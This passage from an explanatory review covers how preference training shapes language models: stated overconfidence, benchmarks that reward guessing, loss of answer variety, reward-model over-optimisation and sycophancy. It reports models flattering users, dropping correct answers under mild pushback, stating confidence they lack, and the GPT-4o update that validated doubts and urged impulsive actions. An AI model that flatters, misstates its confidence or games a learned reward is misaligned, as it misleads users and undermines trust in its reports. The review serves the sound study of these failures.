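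The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but the hedged answers may also have been less accurate. When the team tested chat models on MMLU, answers with a confident phrase were right 53% of the time and hedged answers only 32%. If the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected hedged answers more often.

The reward model penalised hedging much more heavily than the raters had. For questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for replies with a phrase of certainty and −1.86 for hedged replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies implies that 99.7% of people would choose the plain one. The comparison with the raters is rough, because the texts they judged differed in many ways besides hedging.

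Models from different stages of training fit this account. GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning, hedged more often than they expressed certainty. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO, expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. The instructions given to raters may also matter, since OpenAI suspected that telling contractors to reward epistemic humility had made InstructGPT hedge too much.

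The team tested nine chat models on MMLU questions in 2023. Without special prompting, only about 5% of the models' answers contained a phrase expressing doubt or certainty. When prompts asked for such phrases, the share rose to about 65%, but most of the models then expressed certainty more often than doubt.

An answer without such a phrase sounds confident to readers. The team showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin. They had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain statement. When the reply was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

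In a longer game, other participants played 50 rounds and received feedback after each one. One group, for whom Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, made the right decision 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. This group made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% in the later ones, although Marvin's wording matched its accuracy by then. A third group, which saw five hedged right answers instead, recovered fully, from 66% to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, all from the United States, but the results suggest that early overconfidence harms people's decisions for longer than early underconfidence does.

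### The same answer, presented as the model's or the user's

Models trust an answer more when it is presented as their own, and this also affects the confidence they state. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed one of a question's four options in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table gives the average effect of presenting the answer as the model's own.

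| How the model expressed confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.179 |
| Label, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.261 |

A tendency to agree with users, covered in a later section, would have had the opposite effect. The team thinks models treat the fact that they gave an answer as evidence that the answer is good, on the assumption that they would have given a different one if it were not.

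This suggests that users can get a better estimate by putting the question and the chatbot's answer into a new message and asking how likely the answer is to be right, instead of asking the chatbot how sure it is of what it just wrote. The method needs no training and no access to probabilities. The team's claim that it improves calibration by up to 26% refers to the last row of the table, where ECE is 0.261 lower on average when the answer comes from the user. For these labels, the improvement ranged from 0.025 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.436 in Qwen3 30B, and was 0.113 in GPT-5.2.

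Reframing the answer reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. Confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how the model expressed its confidence. The benefit may also differ in everyday use. The test attributed every option to the model, including wrong ones it would never have chosen, whereas in real conversations the fact that the model gave an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. Reframing also helped on maths problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, where it reduced ECE by an average of 0.06 to 0.18.

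### Tests that reward guessing

Raters' preferences can't explain all confident errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way researchers score models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

According to their theory, such errors start in the base model, even if it is well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model can spread its probability over many dates, but it still has to give one of them unless it answers "I don't know".

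Later training could teach models to admit when they don't know an answer, but most benchmarks give no credit for this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

Choosing models by such scores favours guessing, as does the usual reward in RLVR. If a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 70 on average by guessing and 60 by responding "I don't know" to the other 40.

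Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points, a model that is right with probability p can expect a score of

$$p - k(1-p)$$

for answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 3, answering therefore pays only above 75% confidence. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and at 70% it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. In the example above, the model that guesses would get 70 answers right and 30 wrong and score −20, while the model that abstains would keep its 60 points.

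A confidence threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalties to the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests for invented answers would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

Right-or-wrong scoring explains why models guess instead of abstaining, but not why they attach high percentages to their guesses. A program that checks only the answer gives the same mark whether a guess is stated with 55% or 99% confidence. If the question is about the capital of Mauritania, it gives full marks to both "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott", whereas a rater who dislikes hedging may prefer the first.

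The two causes also need different remedies. Training raters to value honest doubt would not change the reward when a program checks a maths answer, and penalising wrong answers on benchmarks would not change what raters prefer. It's hard to say which cause matters more. Kalai and colleagues proved that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing but did not train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

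### Stated confidence in newer models

Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to state their confidence more accurately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right in five reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.48 in the other models. The reasoning models also gave finer estimates, choosing a multiple of 5% in 61% of their replies, compared with 91% for the non-reasoning chat models. But confidence can correlate highly with accuracy without matching it, and overconfidence still grew as tasks became harder.

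*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence. Models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned more, but newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

The leading developers' models differ considerably in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In a test of question-answering agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Modern post-training evidently doesn't have to produce a gap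 as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but outsiders can't tell what made the difference because neither company publishes its full training procedure.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting provides the most favourable evidence, because the answer to a forecasting question is itself a probability. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots built on language models compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

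Results from ForecastBench, another forecasting test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

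In the Metaculus tournaments, a single error made with very high confidence can wipe out a season of gains, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research. Bots that nearly match professionals are therefore unlikely to make many such errors.

A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, because the score also depends on how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster who is right 85% of the time but always states 98% is overconfident by 13 points, yet has a score of 0.14, which is better because lower scores are better.

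The bots also rely on much more than a language model's first estimate. Metaculus describes the winner of its spring 2026 tournament as a system that gathers news, uses several search tools, reads linked pages and combines the results of repeated runs. None of Metaculus's own bots, which all used the same standard prompt, reached the top ten. The bot team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts, so one bot's extreme estimate had little influence.

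Some builders adjust the probabilities afterwards. In the fall 2025 tournament, 38% of the winners capped their bots' forecasts to avoid extreme values. The review also reports that Platt scaling, which corrects forecasts using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, improved the bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025. This suggests that their original probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated.

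Metaculus's standard prompt may help too. It requires the model to describe what happens if nothing changes, then one scenario for each outcome, before stating a probability. Like Tian and colleagues' four-guess prompt, it makes the model consider alternatives first. People who ask a chatbot a factual question rarely give such instructions, so these tournaments are better evidence of how well models can estimate probabilities than of how much confidence their everyday answers convey.

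## Loss of variety, and why repeated sampling stops revealing doubt

A user who distrusts a chatbot's stated confidence can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This needs no access to token probabilities, but it works only if the model gives different answers when it is unsure. Alignment training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the model can repeat the same guess ten times in a row. This loss of variety also makes stories and jokes repetitive, and most research on it has focused on that problem.

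### Variety within and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They compared a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model with one trained further with PPO using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

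The team measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts the average similarity between summaries from one. The third uses a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and counts contradictions as variety. The team applied each measure to the 16 summaries of a single post, and then to a set of one summary per post.

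On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it tended towards one style whatever the prompt. The reward model's preferences can't fully explain this, because when the team used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output.

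The third measure, how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference after RLHF, even though the summaries had become more similar in wording and meaning. Contradictions matter most for detecting doubt, but summarizing a post leaves little room for doubt because the post contains the facts.

The drop in variety also appeared in a second family of models at five sizes, but again only for summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in tests on general instructions. They suspected that their measures suited only short texts and that the greater length of the RLHF answers distorted the comparison.

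RLHF also improved quality over SFT on both familiar and new kinds of prompt, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, both summarisation models lost about the same amount of quality. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, the RLHF model's quality dropped much less than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and variety, but they found the smaller drop in quality only on instructions and the loss of variety only on summaries.

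In their tests, a stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, even though it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The decline can't continue indefinitely as the penalty grows, because with a large enough penalty the best policy is the SFT model itself. But developers can't count on a moderate increase to restore variety.

### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

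Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often reused the same name and relationship, and both examples in the paper are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced other characters, but one of the two stories printed at that temperature broke down into non-words and fragments of code.

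For example, suppose at some point in a story one sensible token has a probability of 98%, and 2,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 2% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the senseless tokens' combined share rises to 35%. The program applies the temperature at every token, so a story of 50 tokens has many chances to go wrong.

Slocum and colleagues instead gave entropy a larger weight during training, which in theory acts like a temperature applied to whole answers. At a temperature of 2, an answer that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely, and the answers keep the same order. The model's stories became more varied, with much less damage to the text.

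Losing variety can also make a model less likely to solve a hard problem in several attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A model that kept this split would have a 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If the starting model uses both methods equally, then by their formula the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would use coordinates in 1.7% of attempts and have a 16% chance of trying them at least once in ten.

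### Raters' liking for familiar text

By the formula for the optimal policy, two equally good jokes should stay as likely relative to each other as they were in the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters break such ties by choosing the more familiar text. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

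where r_true is the answer's real quality, the second term represents its familiarity and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive α raises the starting model's probabilities to a power above one, which sharpens them. If α equals β, the power is 2, so two equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at 0.69 and 0.31.

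The team tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both highly statistically significant. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality in other ways. For example, a clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful.

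The bias may also cause less sharpening than these figures imply. The formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, but the team estimated α from the average log probability per token. At β = 0.1, applying an α of 0.57 directly gives a power of 6.7. Dividing α by the length of a 100-token answer first gives a power of only 1.06.

In a further test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. The rate was lowest for human judgments of summaries, at 52% to 56%. It was 58% to 60% on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

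### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy in which the user asks for five coffee jokes together with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke five times. The paper argues that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five with probabilities is a varied set.

The prompt was tested on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives average variety scores, based on differences in meaning, for 30 outputs per prompt.

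| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, asking for a list produced most of the gain, and adding probabilities brought a smaller improvement. But when human raters judged poems and stories, a plain list helped little and the probabilities produced most of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 87% with probabilities and 93% without, while Llama 8B's was 94% with them and 92% without.

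In response to 600 ordinary requests to roll a fair die, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4 on 297 occasions, 5 on 224 and never 1. With the probability prompt, its rolls were spread almost evenly across the six numbers.

The prompt also helped the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. After DPO, the model's creative writing kept about a quarter of the base model's variety with ordinary requests and two-thirds with the new prompt. The model could evidently still produce much of the variety that ordinary requests no longer drew out. Tian and colleagues' four-guess prompt, which improved the calibration of stated confidence, similarly makes a model list alternatives with probabilities.

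### Estimating doubt from the spread of meanings

Agreement among samples is a common basis for estimating uncertainty. Different wordings of the same answer shouldn't count as disagreement, so a method called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A program samples several answers to a question and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model. It then computes

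$$H = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten agree, it is 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Among questions with an entropy of zero, the method can't rank one answer as more doubtful than another, so its AUROC is 0.5.

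Reward maximisation makes such agreement much more common. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, ten samples will all give that answer less than 1% of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.1, a 60% preference among raters becomes a probability of about 0.98, and ten samples will all give the preferred answer 84% of the time.

Ten samples are also too few to distinguish between high probabilities, because they will usually all agree whether the answer's probability is 0.99 or 0.9999. The token probabilities can differ between these cases, so they may contain information about doubt that sampling misses.

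### How often ten samples agree

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. (Here, "alignment tax" means the loss of information about uncertainty, not the loss of ability that Ouyang and colleagues described.) In the main test, all ten sampled answers fell into one group on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives results for the first 200 questions, using the same grouping rule.

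| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Zephyr series: base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr series: after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr series: after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B series: base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 8B series: after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
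| Tülu 3 8B series: after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The difference between the two Qwen versions is large, but Qwen's developers have not released a copy from after SFT, so nobody can tell which stage produced it. Liu blames DPO based on the Zephyr series, where the share of questions with one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% after DPO, or from three questions to eight. The average number of groups fell about as much during SFT as during DPO, so both stages seem to have contributed equally.

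Tülu 3 lost almost no variety on this test, so whether a preference stage makes samples agree depends on the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 lost most of its variety, but they tested creative writing and a much larger version of the model. The smaller version may still have become more certain than its base, despite its varied output. In Huang and colleagues' tests of that series, the entropy of the first token fell by almost half.

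### How much depends on the grouping rule

Liu's main rule groups two answers by spelling, if the pairs of neighbouring letters they share make up at least 40% of all the pairs found in either. It groups "The capital is Paris" with "The capital is Lyon", because they share 14 of 22 pairs, but it can separate two answers that make the same point in different words. A base model that rambles will therefore seem highly varied even if it keeps giving the same answer.

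A rule based on numerical representations of meaning raised the 40% figure to 79%. A rule close to the original semantic entropy method, in which each answer must imply the other, gave a rate of only 6% to 9% on the 200-question set, compared with 28.5% with the spelling rule. Liu argues that this rule is too strict for long answers, because two replies can make the same point with different supporting details. That's plausible, but the main figure is still not the lowest estimate, even though Liu calls the spelling rule the most conservative.

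For Mistral-7B, the rate was 1% by spelling and 78% by meaning, though the second figure comes from only 50 questions. A different program for representing meaning gave 92% on the same questions. Liu takes the agreement on a high overall rate as independent confirmation, but the two programs' group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03), which suggests that at least one of the programs does not reliably identify which questions have lost variety.

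The paper's sensitivity test for the spelling rule is also puzzling. A higher threshold requires answers to share more letter pairs before they are grouped together, so fewer questions should end up with a single group. Yet the reported share of such questions rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5.

Answer length also has a large effect. When Liu raised the limit on Qwen3-14B's answers from 40 tokens to 200, the share of questions whose sampled answers all formed one group, when grouped by spelling, fell from 32% to 8% on a set of 50 questions. Part of this fall comes from grouping by spelling, because longer answers leave more room for different wording. In another small test, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share from 62% to 38%, so even with very random sampling, many questions still produced only one group.

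Because of these uncertainties, 40% is a poor estimate of how often aligned models in general repeat themselves. The comparison between Qwen3-14B and its base model is more informative because it applies the same rule to both, but the difference could be much larger or smaller under another rule.

### What token probabilities still reveal

Liu also tested token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it writes a single answer. On the questions where all ten samples fell into one group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.500 for sampling. Token entropy also doesn't require the ten extra answers that sampling does.

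An AUROC of 0.603 is still weak. On questions where the samples did differ, token entropy scored 0.587 and semantic entropy 0.572, so neither was much use on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite models to repeat common errors confidently. Token entropy did better on school maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the answers raised accuracy there from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping the shorter half raised it to 96.0%, so answer length was a better signal.

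Liu's explanation is that preference training removes variety between answers while leaving much of the uncertainty within each one. The Zephyr series doesn't support this well, because token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the DPO model, while the average number of groups fell by only 14%. The comparison is rough because the number of groups can't exceed ten.

Repeated sampling can still reveal doubt in a model whose answers vary. When Liu let Mistral-7B write up to 200 tokens, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.639 on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Before relying on sampling, a user can sample ten answers to each of a set of typical questions and count how often all ten agree. This check needs no answer key, but the rule for deciding which answers count as the same has to suit the questions.

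### When agreement is desirable

Less variety is often better when a question has one right answer. A model in Liu's tests was asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and it answered ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. Different answers would have been worse for the user.

If a model has kept its uncertainty, an operator can generate the reply at temperature zero and draw extra, hidden samples at a higher temperature. When Liu asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, the samples split between "The British are coming!", a popular misquotation, and "The Regulars are coming out", the historical version. A program could use that split to warn the user or look up the answer.

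For open-ended requests, variety is useful but is a poor measure of doubt. Ten different jokes would get the highest possible semantic entropy score, even if all of them were good. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may suit tasks that need many different outputs, such as writing stories or generating candidates for a reward model to choose from. They see RLHF as the better choice for chatbots, whose users often send prompts unlike those in the training data.

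## Agreement with the user, longer answers and other learned biases

Maximising a learned reward makes a model's answers more alike. It also gives them more of the features that raters prefer or reward models score highly, such as agreement with the user and greater length. Raters choose between answers based partly on these features and partly on quality, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward the features too. With the small KL penalties that developers normally use, even a slight preference for a feature can have a large effect on the model's answers.

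### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of training a policy further and further towards an imperfect reward. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results.

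They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

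Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and the constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Those distances correspond to choosing the best of about 150 and about 24 million answers, respectively. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

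Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, in that it did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy learns that longer is always better, and training against the proxy keeps lengthening answers after the extra text has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain would be illusory,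 but the gold score would still rise.

Later papers found the same pattern with other models and training methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its updated formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. That paper used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

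These experiments measure how far a reward model's scores depart from its judge's, and they assume the judge is correct. If raters like flattery, flattering answers get higher gold scores too, so studying sycophancy requires some check on the raters.

### Agreement with mistaken users

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran four tests on five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

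- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on arguments, poems and maths solutions. Their comments were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- **Pushback.** After an answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and the assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.
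- **Suggested answers.** When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop and GPT-4 was the most robust.
- **Repeated mistakes.** The user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the error, although they named the right poet when asked directly.

The pushback test is relevant to calibration because assistants gave up correct answers even when they had stated high confidence in them. A user therefore couldn't take that confidence as a sign that the assistant would keep its answer after a mild objection.

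### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to find out what human raters had favoured. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

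Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, training at β = 0.1 would turn a 56% preference into an elevenfold increase in the odds of the model giving the preferred answer.

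Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user in three datasets. The last column gives the difference between "more" and "less" for invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

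| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. But the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims varied widely between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment used annotators from five countries in a project designed to study diverse values. Who rates the answers, and in what role, evidently matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even a dataset full of valid claims could be a problem, because a reward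 model might learn from it that agreement is good in general.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and the reward model used to train Claude 2 favoured true answers over persuasive false ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, selected the most convincing of 4,096 answers that endorsed it. The reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it favoured detail and the bare corrections gave no explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

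Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt users' suggested answers or repeat their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

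### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a theorem that explains how the same procedure can push agreement either way. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With β as the weight of the KL penalty (the paper uses its inverse), the change in the rate of agreement is

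$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{Z}.$$

To prove this, we use the fact that the optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so its rate of agreement is the starting model's average of A exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β), the change in the rate of agreement is the covariance of A and exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than its other answers.

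If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change can also be written as

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0,$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over corrections.

Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief 20% of the time. Every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.2 and every correction a reward of 0, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.28. The change is 0.16 × 6.39 / 2.28, or 0.45, so the trained model endorses the belief 65% of the time. The same rewards would add little agreement if the starting model rarely agreed with the user. A model that endorsed the belief 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.7%.

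Average rewards can be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose instead that 90% of the agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1 and the other 10% are unusually persuasive and have a reward of 0.5. Their average reward is −0.04, below the corrections' reward of 0. At β = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. At β = 0.1, the few persuasive answers make up most of the output and agreement rises to 79%.

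When β is large, only the average rewards matter. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. Corrections can therefore have the higher average reward even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11.

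The theorem also leads to a remedy. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that only one such policy exists, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

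In the example that went from 20% to 65%, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 20%. In the example with a few persuasive answers, it is 0.27. The penalty is zero when training would reduce agreement anyway. It only prevents an increase, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. The paper doesn't test the penalty in training.

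To test the mechanism, the team took many questions that included a false suggestion from the user and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. They then scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimizing against a reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on a large minority of questions, even when the reward model scores corrections higher on most of them.

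### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy followed an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

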